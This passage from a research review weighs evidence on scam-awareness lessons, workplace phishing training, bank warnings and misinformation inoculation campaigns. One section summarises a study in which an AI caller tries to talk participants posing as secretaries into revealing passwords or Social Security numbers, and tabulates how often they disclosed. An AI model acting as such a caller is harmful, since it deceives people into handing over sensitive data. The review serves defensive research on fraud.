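At first, the lessons reduced interest in the fraudulent offers by about 40% and interest in the genuine one by only 7% to 12%, so people had become more discerning as well as more cautious. Six months later, a single lesson had no detectable effect. A reminder lesson three months before the final test preserved a reduction of 9.5%, but people who got it still found the fraudulent offers more attractive than the genuine ones. Because the others had gone six months without a lesson, the remaining benefit may come from having had a recent lesson more than from having had two.

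The reminder barely helped the third of participants with the lowest scores on cognitive tests or the third who knew least about finance. Text alone may even have harmed the low-scoring cognitive group. Six months later, its members who had only read the text rated the fraudulent offers 5.9 percentage points less likely to lose money than similar people who had received no lesson did. Burke and colleagues suggest that people with higher cognitive ability can process written information better. They found no such difference for the video.

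Investment fraud accounts for most recorded AI-related losses, so the lesson's subject is relevant even though the trial didn't use AI. But participants judged written offers using imaginary money, and nobody pressured them to decide.

#### Mock scam calls

*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) describes two older trials that more closely resembled real scam calls. In one, in 2003, the AARP Foundation had volunteers ring people whose names the FBI had found on fraudsters' call lists. The volunteers reached 119 people, warning some about telephone fraud and asking the others about television programmes. Within five days, each person received a mock fraudulent sales call, and those who had heard the warning were significantly less susceptible.

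Scheibe and colleagues published a larger trial in 2014 with 895 past fraud victims, who received the mock call two or four weeks after the warning. A warning about the same scam produced more outright refusals than a warning about a different one, but its effect seemed to fade. The warning about a different scam also helped, and its effect didn't seem to fade, which is evidence that resistance transfers from one scam to another. These results are encouraging because criminals had targeted the participants before. However, each warning took a personal phone call from a volunteer, and past victims may listen more carefully than other people.

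#### A game about scams

*ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) is the clearest application of inoculation to scams. In a randomised trial with 3,000 people in India, one group spent about 15 minutes playing a mobile game that simulated scams and explained tactics such as false authority and urgency. A second group watched awareness videos and read safety tips, and a third played a simple game about a dinosaur. Everyone then judged five scams and five genuine offers.

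The scam game improved people's ability to identify scams more than the videos and tips did. Roy and colleagues call the effect "moderate". Both kinds of lesson also made people more suspicious of some genuine offers, such as cashback rewards. After 21 days that suspicion had gone, while the improvement in spotting scams remained. But the researchers seem to have followed up with only the two groups that received a lesson, so it is unclear how an untrained group would have scored by then.

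The test also asked participants how likely they were to continue with each offer. This is a closer measure of whether they would lose money than whether they labeled the offer a scam, but the main results cover only the labels.

### Phishing training at work

Employers can test their staff by sending them simulated phishing emails without warning. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an eight-month test in 2023 on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American healthcare organisation. Employees who clicked on a link saw one of four kinds of lesson, or an error page if they were in a randomly chosen control group.

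On average, employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group, a relative reduction of 9.5%. The choice of email mattered far more. HR Dive reports that 1.8% of employees clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for a false update to the holiday policy.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than those who received one without finishing it. They may already have been more careful, although employees who completed a static page weren't similarly less likely to click.

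Earlier studies were often more favourable to training. Ho and colleagues point out that many of them used volunteers, who in one case spent 15 minutes on the training. In some workplaces, employees clicked less over time, but without a control group the researchers couldn't tell whether training had helped or the later emails were less convincing. Siadati and colleagues also found a benefit in a study of 19,000 employees, but didn't assign training at random. In a randomised trial with 14,000 employees, Lain and colleagues found no benefit over 15 months and some evidence of harm. The better-controlled workplace studies therefore suggest a very small effect, at least for lessons that people can close immediately.

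The content of the lesson may also matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns among 19,341 university staff. People who clicked on one email were more likely to click on the next, even after the researchers adjusted for lasting differences between people. Lessons that pointed out the clues in an email slightly strengthened this tendency. Lessons that urged people to report suspicious messages, or that explained how emotions and mental shortcuts mislead people, largely eliminated it.

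This offers some support for teaching people what to do instead of what to look for. But each lesson accompanied a different email, and with only 17 emails, the effect of the lesson is hard to separate from that of the email.

### Secretaries and an AI caller

Of these studies, *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* comes closest to testing instructions against a live AI caller. Participants played a company secretary, and the AI tried to get a password, a Social Security number or the chief executive's phone number from them. The researchers gave stronger instructions to each successive group of 60. The table leaves out a few calls in which the software failed or the participant gave false information.

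| Instructions to the "secretary" | Disclosed | Refused | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 | 6 | 6 |
| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 | 5 | 16 |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 23 | 25 | 11 |
| Be careful, because callers have tricked the company before | 20 | 25 | 15 |

People who deferred offered to transfer the call to a colleague or asked the caller to send an email, which is similar to hanging up and ringing back. The general instruction seems to have encouraged deferring, but refusals rose only when people had examples of what to protect. A specific rule may be easier to follow because the listener doesn't have to decide during the call whether a password counts as sensitive.

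A third of participants still disclosed the information after the strongest warning. The study also ran the groups one after another instead of assigning people to them at random, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the change. The participants had heard the instructions minutes earlier and no one they loved was in danger, so a parent who read a leaflet last year would probably do worse when faced with a real scam.

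### Older people at risk of dementia

*Ability to Detect Digital Risks* (Ferreira, Karnikowski and colleagues, 2025) studied 101 Brazilians aged 60 to 81. About half scored low enough on a cognitive test that the researchers considered them at risk of dementia. Some participants took a 32-hour course on financial abuse, online security, basic digital skills and judging news, while a control group didn't. Before and after the course, both groups said how they would handle 12 situations involving digital risks.

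People who took the course improved significantly more than the control group only in media education, which covers misinformation. They did not improve significantly more in dealing with financial abuse or digital security, the subjects most relevant to scams. People at risk of dementia gave riskier answers than the others both before and after the course.

It isn't clear which group benefited more. The paper's results section reports a significant improvement in media education among people at risk of dementia, but its discussion says people without that risk gained more in that area. The study divided about 100 people among four groups, which is too few to determine which group benefited more. The researchers also recruited people who had joined the course, and they may have been unusually motivated.

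Ferreira and colleagues report that a board game about fraud, studied in Hong Kong by Chung and Yeung, made older players less susceptible, including in a simulated phone call. Practising a response may suit older people better than lessons on technical subjects such as multi-factor authentication, which Ferreira and colleagues say can make them anxious. Advice such as "hang up and ring your son" needs no technical vocabulary, but someone with a failing memory may forget it when a scammer calls.

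### Warnings and real losses

Almost none of these studies measured the money people lost. The Danish study by Jensen and colleagues did, and it tested the call-back rule. In September 2020, the bank Spar Nord sent an online message telling customers over 40 to end any call that asked for personal information or login codes and to contact the bank. The researchers examined 247 customers who were defrauded in the six months before or after the message, 149 of them through phone calls. They compared older with younger customers and found no significant effect of the message.

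The bank didn't know who had read the message, so the study was more a test of mass messages than of the rule itself. Fraud was rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit. One of the bank's experts also noted that criminals often pose as the bank or the police, and that it is odd for a bank to tell customers not to trust callers from the bank.

Some organisations report much better results from warnings, but on weaker evidence. The Decision Lab's *Scam warning letters and risky financial transfers* reports that letters from Australia's consumer regulator to likely victims led to a 75% fall in risky transfers. Part of that fall could have happened without the letters, since some victims run out of money or realise on their own that something is wrong.

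### Protection that doesn't depend on the victim

Banks can enforce some of these rules so that customers don't have to remember them. They can require a delay before a large or unusual payment, however urgent the caller sounds. *Solutions to Protect Consumers from Fraud in Digital Finance* (Chang, Duflos and Chalwe-Mulenga, 2026) includes deliberate pauses and checks among the measures that have shown some success. But delays also hold up genuine emergency payments, and they wouldn't have stopped Anthony from handing over cash unless the bank had questioned his withdrawals too.

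Warnings at the moment of payment are gentler because the customer can ignore them. The Australian bank NAB says in *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) that, over two months, customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments after it warned them of a possible scam. The amount saved is probably lower, because some of those payments may have been genuine and some customers may have paid the scammer another way.

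Automated checks require even less effort from customers. EBA CLEARING, which runs payment systems for European banks, says early users of its fraud detection system had 35% less fraud. That is a larger reduction than most training achieves, but the figure comes from the provider, and there was no control group. HR Dive reports that Ho and colleagues recommend two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website to counter password theft. Such a manager won't fill in a password on a fake site, however convincing the site looks.

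Refunds help people when other protections fail. Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom scammers trick into transferring money. Chang and colleagues report that victims got back £173 million in the first year, 88% of the money lost in the scams covered, compared with 65% in 2023 under a voluntary scheme. The two schemes aren't fully comparable. Refunds don't prevent scams, and they don't cover international transfers, so a payment like Deborah Del Mastro's to Mexico wouldn't qualify even if she had a British account.

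Customers can also name a trusted contact in advance for the bank to ring if it suspects fraud. The evidence that this helps is indirect. In most of the Danish analyses, customers with a partner were less likely to become victims, perhaps because they had someone to ask. Scientific American cites a 2018 study in which the lack of a trustworthy network of friends or family best distinguished older fraud victims from other older people.

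The most isolated customers may have nobody to name as a contact, and a contact can also be the person stealing from them. Nearly half of scams against older people involve those closest to them, according to Scientific American. Button and colleagues note that the risk of financial abuse grows when someone else manages the money of a person with severe dementia. A bank could reduce that risk by letting the contact confirm a story or ask for a delay, but not access the account.

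## Whether protection lasts and reaches whole populations

A lesson protects only people who receive it, remember it and use it, whereas a bank can delay unusual payments for all its customers at once. To protect a whole population, a campaign has to reach people, work outside the laboratory, give protection that lasts until they encounter a deception, and help the groups most at risk. The evidence on reach is much stronger than the evidence on the other three requirements.

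### The largest campaign

Around the June 2024 European Parliament elections, Google, its unit Jigsaw, and Moonshot, an organisation that works against online harms, advertised three inoculation videos on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The videos covered scapegoating (blaming a person or group for a complex problem), discrediting (attacking someone's reputation) and decontextualisation (presenting something without the context that would change its meaning).

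Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* reports that the videos reached more than 120 million people. Its figures for each video and country add up to about 124 million, so the total seems to count anyone who saw all three videos as three people. If most viewers saw all three, the campaign reached closer to 40 million different people, still far more than any training course could.

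Few people seem to have remembered the campaign. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 19,735 people about three months after the elections. Among those who watched one of the campaign's videos in the survey and said whether they had seen any of them before, only about 3% said they had. More than 60% of the sample lived in the five countries where the campaign mainly advertised (France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Belgium).

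### What viewers learned

Biddlestone and colleagues ran 13 surveys of people aged 45 or over in 12 EU countries. Participants watched either one of the inoculation videos or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. They then rated how manipulative 16 or 18 headlines were and said which technique, if any, each used and whether they would share it. About half the headlines were manipulative, and the others covered the same topics neutrally. The main videos lasted 50 seconds, and the surveys in France, Germany and Italy also tested 20-second versions.

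The table gives the range of effects across the three videos, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | 50-second videos | 20-second videos |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between ratings of manipulative and neutral headlines | +0.08 to +0.12 | +0.03 to +0.09 |
| Naming the technique in a manipulative headline | +0.21 to +0.36 | +0.10 to +0.28 |
| Recognising that a neutral headline used no technique | −0.20 to −0.13 | −0.24 to −0.09 |
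| Preference for sharing neutral headlines over manipulative ones | +0.07 to +0.18 | +0.08 to +0.13 |

All three long videos widened the gap between ratings of manipulative and neutral headlines, by about 0.2 or 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Among the short videos, only the one on discrediting did so reliably. People rated the manipulative headlines as more manipulative than before and the neutral ones about the same, so on this measure the videos did not cause the general suspicion that critics found with games such as Bad News.

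The paper's largest effect, 0.38 standard deviations, is for naming techniques ("technique discernment"), but that score is misleading. It is the percentage of manipulative headlines a person got right minus the percentage of neutral headlines they got right. Someone who answered everything correctly would therefore score zero, while someone who saw the technique in every headline would get the maximum.

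The score therefore rises when people wrongly identify a manipulation technique in a neutral headline, which they did after every video. The long scapegoating video made people roughly 14 percentage points more likely to name scapegoating correctly, but about 8 points less likely to recognise that a neutral headline used no technique. That is a net improvement, but a much smaller one than readers would expect from the 0.38 figure. Moonshot concluded that the videos "did not make individuals distrustful of accurate information", which is consistent with the ratings but not with these answers.

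### Results outside the laboratory

During the campaign, YouTube asked a sample of users one question about a technique within 48 hours of showing them a video. Across 304,565 answers in four countries, viewers answered correctly 1.53 percentage points more often than people who hadn't seen the video, or about one extra correct answer for every 65 viewers. The discrediting video had no effect in Germany or Poland, and the scapegoating video had no effect in Poland.

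Moonshot multiplied these gains by the number of viewers to estimate that at least 1.5 million people had improved. The calculation again counts a person once for each video they watched. It also estimates how many people could recognise a technique within two days, which does not show that they became harder to deceive.

An earlier American campaign did better. According to Harvard Chan School, about a million YouTube users saw videos from the set that Roozenbeek and colleagues developed, and viewers did 5% to 10% better than a control group on the quiz. YouTube gave that quiz within 24 hours, so the result is little help in judging how long the benefit lasts.

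#### An advertisement on Instagram

In February 2025, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues showed a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation to 375,597 Instagram users in the United Kingdom, aged 18 to 34 (*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, 2026). Its example was an invented headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer". Between one and ten days later, the researchers used a poll to show users another invented headline and ask which technique it used. Of the users who had seen the advertisement, 59.6% answered correctly, compared with 38.2% of the control group. Five months later, the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%.

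The 21-point difference comes from 806 answers, 403 from each group, to a single question. Users could choose only "fearmongering" or "false dilemma", with no option for a headline that used neither. The poll therefore tested whether users could label a frightening headline correctly, and it can't show whether they became better at telling manipulative content from honest content.

The comparison between the groups is also weaker than it looks. Instagram's advertising tools don't allow random assignment, so van der Linden and colleagues put users born in April, July or October in the control group. Birth month would have been a good substitute for random assignment if they had compared everyone in both groups. But among treated users, they polled only the 45,285 who had watched at least half of the advertisement, about 12% of those it reached, and they set no similar requirement for the control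 group.

People who watch half of an advertisement about manipulation may already be more interested in the subject, or better at this kind of question. Treated users were more than twice as likely to answer the poll (0.85% compared with 0.34%) and about three times as likely to click a link to learn more. The advertisement may have caused some of that interest, but selecting attentive viewers could explain much of it.

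Selection could also explain why the benefit seemed to last. The gap was just as wide five months later, as it would be if the treated group had been better at the question from the start. The later answers probably came from different members of the two groups, so they don't track any one person's memory. Even if the treatment caused the whole 21-point difference, that difference applied to 12% of the people reached. Averaged over everyone reached, it is about 2.6 points, similar to the small gain on YouTube.

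Jigsaw funded the Instagram study, and three of its five authors worked for Reality Team, a non-profit that helped design the campaign. Google and Jigsaw also funded *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*. Google owns YouTube, and teaching viewers to resist manipulation is less work for a platform than removing manipulative content, so the company has an interest in good results. That doesn't mean the findings are wrong, and a Google researcher also co-wrote the least favourable field test.

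#### What people do in a feed

In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) measured behaviour in two campaigns that targeted 967,640 users of Twitter, now X, with an inoculation video or a control video. They expected people who saw the inoculation video to engage less with negative, emotional posts and to share less from unreliable sources. The paper's keywords include "null results".

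Experiments with simulated feeds have produced mixed results. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed 2,430 people in Britain real misinformation posts on an imitation platform. Inoculation reduced engagement with those posts more than tagging them as false did. But in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) asked whether people who can name a technique in a quiz also notice it unprompted while scrolling, and found that the benefit was limited.

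*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates the effect on a whole platform by modeling what would happen if Twitter users received the YouTube videos. The model assumes that the effect carries over from YouTube to Twitter, that it lasts a full month, and that sharing falls in proportion to the improvement in quiz scores. Experiments on memory cast doubt on the effect lasting a month, and the null results on Twitter count against the proportional drop in sharing.

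### How quickly protection fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments in the United States. One used a text that prepared people for a misleading petition about climate science, another used the game Bad News, and three used a video about emotional language. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better inoculated people did than control groups. The video figures come from the last experiment.

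| Format | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text's effect fell by about half in eight days and then faded more slowly, much as people forget other things they have learned. The Instagram advertisement's effect, by contrast, didn't shrink at all in five months, which would be remarkable if it were real. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a message about a single technique is easier to remember. But the video in this table also covered a single technique, and its effect shrank somewhat within a month.

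People who reread the text as a booster after about eight days did better at 29 days than people who had read it once, but the difference could be due to chance. A five-minute booster version of Bad News helped players remember the original game but did not detectably improve their judgement of misleading posts.

Without a booster, the video's effect at 29 days was 0.23. A second video that explained the technique again, without the emotional warning, raised it to 0.44. Repeating the original video gave 0.25, and a video that only warned people about manipulation gave 0.26. Reminding people what to look for seems to work better than warning them again.

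Even the figure of 0.23 may be too favourable, because everyone in that experiment practised by judging a set of posts right after the first video. In an earlier experiment each person took the test only once, and Maertens and colleagues report that without a booster the video's effect lost statistical significance within two weeks. They suggest that the test itself acts as a booster, but people who see such a video as an advertisement on YouTube usually take no test.

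Across all the formats, how much of the lesson people remembered best predicted how well they resisted misinformation, while their motivation to resist it mattered less. If protection depends on memory, it will presumably fade fastest in people whose memory is failing, though none of the five experiments tested this. These people are also among the most vulnerable to scams.

Many participants dropped out. In the text and game experiments, almost half of those due back after a month either didn't return or returned outside the permitted dates. The last video experiment started with 5,703 usable responses and ended with 2,220 people, a loss of about 60%. Dropout rates were similar across groups, so the comparisons are probably fair for people who finish such studies. But people who return for three sessions may also remember lessons better than the wider audience of a public campaign would.

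### Applying the results to AI-generated deception

These campaigns taught people about manipulation in general. Moonshot defines decontextualisation to include AI-generated content presented without context, but the survey tested it with written descriptions, such as one of a peaceful photograph under the headline "Violent protest against the law!" The survey did not include cloned voices, deepfakes or conversations with chatbots.

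There is some evidence that learning about one manipulation technique helps people recognise others. In the EU surveys, the long video about decontextualisation also helped people judge headlines that used scapegoating or discrediting. But it also made them rate neutral headlines on the scapegoating topics as more manipulative, so part of the transfer was increased suspicion. Roy and colleagues, who designed the Indian game about scams, argue that lessons on techniques should stay useful because the techniques persist while particular scams change. This is a good reason to teach techniques, though applying a lesson to another kind of headline is a much smaller step than applying it to a phone call.

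The results could carry over fairly well to AI-written propaganda. A language model can blame a minority for a housing shortage just as a human propagandist would, and a reader can recognise scapegoating without knowing who wrote the text. The reader would still have to notice the technique without being reminded, weeks after seeing the video, and then decide not to believe or share the post.

A parent who receives a fake kidnapping call would have to do much more. They would have to recognise fear as a possible sign of deception while feeling it, remember a lesson that was about headlines, and act on their doubt by ringing the child. An advertisement that taught parents only to ring the child would depend much less on their applying a lesson to a new situation, but neither campaign included that advice.

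A campaign could be worthwhile even if its effect were very small, because advertisements are cheap. The Instagram video cost $8.25 per thousand times it was shown, or $8,250 per million. Among Americans aged 60 and over who lost money to fraud, the median loss was $900, so an advertisement that prevented ten such losses per million showings would pay for itself. However, no study has measured whether these advertisements prevent any losses.

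### People whom campaigns miss

The two campaigns targeted different age groups for much the same reason. Moonshot targeted people over 45 because research linked older age to lower digital literacy, and lower digital literacy to greater susceptibility. van der Linden and colleagues targeted people aged 18 to 34 because other research found younger people more susceptible to misinformation. Both choices are defensible, since sharing false news is different from believing it. The older group is the better target for preventing large financial losses.

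The EU surveys show that people over 45 can learn from these videos, but not whether they learn as well as younger people, because the surveys included nobody younger. Biddlestone and colleagues point out that the same videos had larger effects in a Hungarian study of all ages, which suggests that younger people may benefit more. Most effects didn't vary with age within their own sample, but the short video on discrediting improved ratings only among its younger participants.

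The average age was 57, and people in their eighties were probably rare. The researchers also excluded around 30% of otherwise eligible people for failing attention checks. This is normal in online surveys, but it may have removed many people with poor concentration or memory.

Education made more difference than age in some of the tests. Moonshot reported that the scapegoating video improved answers by 3.7 percentage points among people with more education and by 0.6 points among those with less. For the discrediting video, the gains were 2.8 and 0.15 points. The decontextualisation video showed no such difference. These figures seem to come from the flawed technique score, so they may partly reflect which group became more suspicious. But if they reflect learning, a campaign like this would widen the gap between people who are already well equipped to spot manipulation and everyone else.

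Ratings improved significantly in only five countries, Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Poland. The technique score rose only in Bulgaria, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Romania and Spain, and the video on decontextualisation lowered it in Dutch-speaking Belgium. These results contradict Moonshot's statement that the videos were effective in every country studied. But Ireland, Bulgaria and Lithuania each had only about 550 participants, divided among four groups. That is too few to detect effects this small, so the lack of a significant result there doesn't mean the videos failed.

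Online advertisements can't reach people who are offline, but scammers can still phone them. Moonshot says it reached all YouTube users over 45 in the countries where it advertised, but that leaves out people who don't use YouTube or the other two platforms. On Instagram, Meta's software also favoured showing the video to users it predicted would respond, so people who ignore such messages would have been less likely to see it. Reaching people these advertisements miss may take phone calls, like those AARP's volunteers made to people on fraudsters' lists, or help from relatives, whom Europeans in the surveys trusted more than politicians or celebrities to deliver this kind of message.

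Language is less of an obstacle than it once was. Moonshot produced its videos in 24 EU languages and in Russian, Arabic and Turkish, which many immigrants speak, but the surveys tested only 11 languages, none of them Russian, Arabic or Turkish. Speakers of Catalan, Basque or Romani had to watch in another language. A translated video helps only if the platform shows it to people who speak that language, and the campaign's results don't show how many immigrants saw a version in their first language.

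### Evidence from lower-income countries

BBC Media Action, the BBC's international development charity, has run some of the few trials outside rich countries. Its *Digital and media literacy* describes a pilot with the University of Cambridge before Tunisia's 2022 elections and later work in Libya with the United Nations Development Programme. The Libyan project used El Kul ("For Everyone"), a current affairs platform that already had more than a million weekly users. The videos therefore came from a trusted source in a country where people have reason to doubt much of what they see.

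The charity made two videos and tested them in two randomised trials. In an account republished as Genetic Literacy Project's *How to “vaccinate” against mis- and disinformation* (2026), it reports that people made better decisions about sharing content that used scapegoating, and became better at recognising emotionally manipulative language. The account gives no effect sizes or numbers of participants. It also mentions a different improvement for each technique, so the videos may not have improved both outcomes for both techniques. The results are encouraging, but too vague to compare with the European ones.

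India has more trials, and they conflict. One found a large gain from Bad News that later researchers couldn't reproduce. Biddlestone and colleagues cite another, by Harjani and colleagues, in which a game had no effect. The clearest success is the scam game, which the researchers designed for people in India and tested on the kinds of offers they receive. Moonshot similarly says videos with local influencers have worked better in some places than animations made for many countries, though the influencer videos cost more and take longer to produce.

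Cheap phones and mobile payments expose many people in poorer countries to fraud before they have had much practice online. A $50 loss there can do more harm than a $900 loss to an American with savings. Some can't read a written lesson, so a short video or voice message in their own language may suit them better. The Libyan and Indian trials show that researchers can test such lessons locally, but none of the trials measured whether people lost less money.
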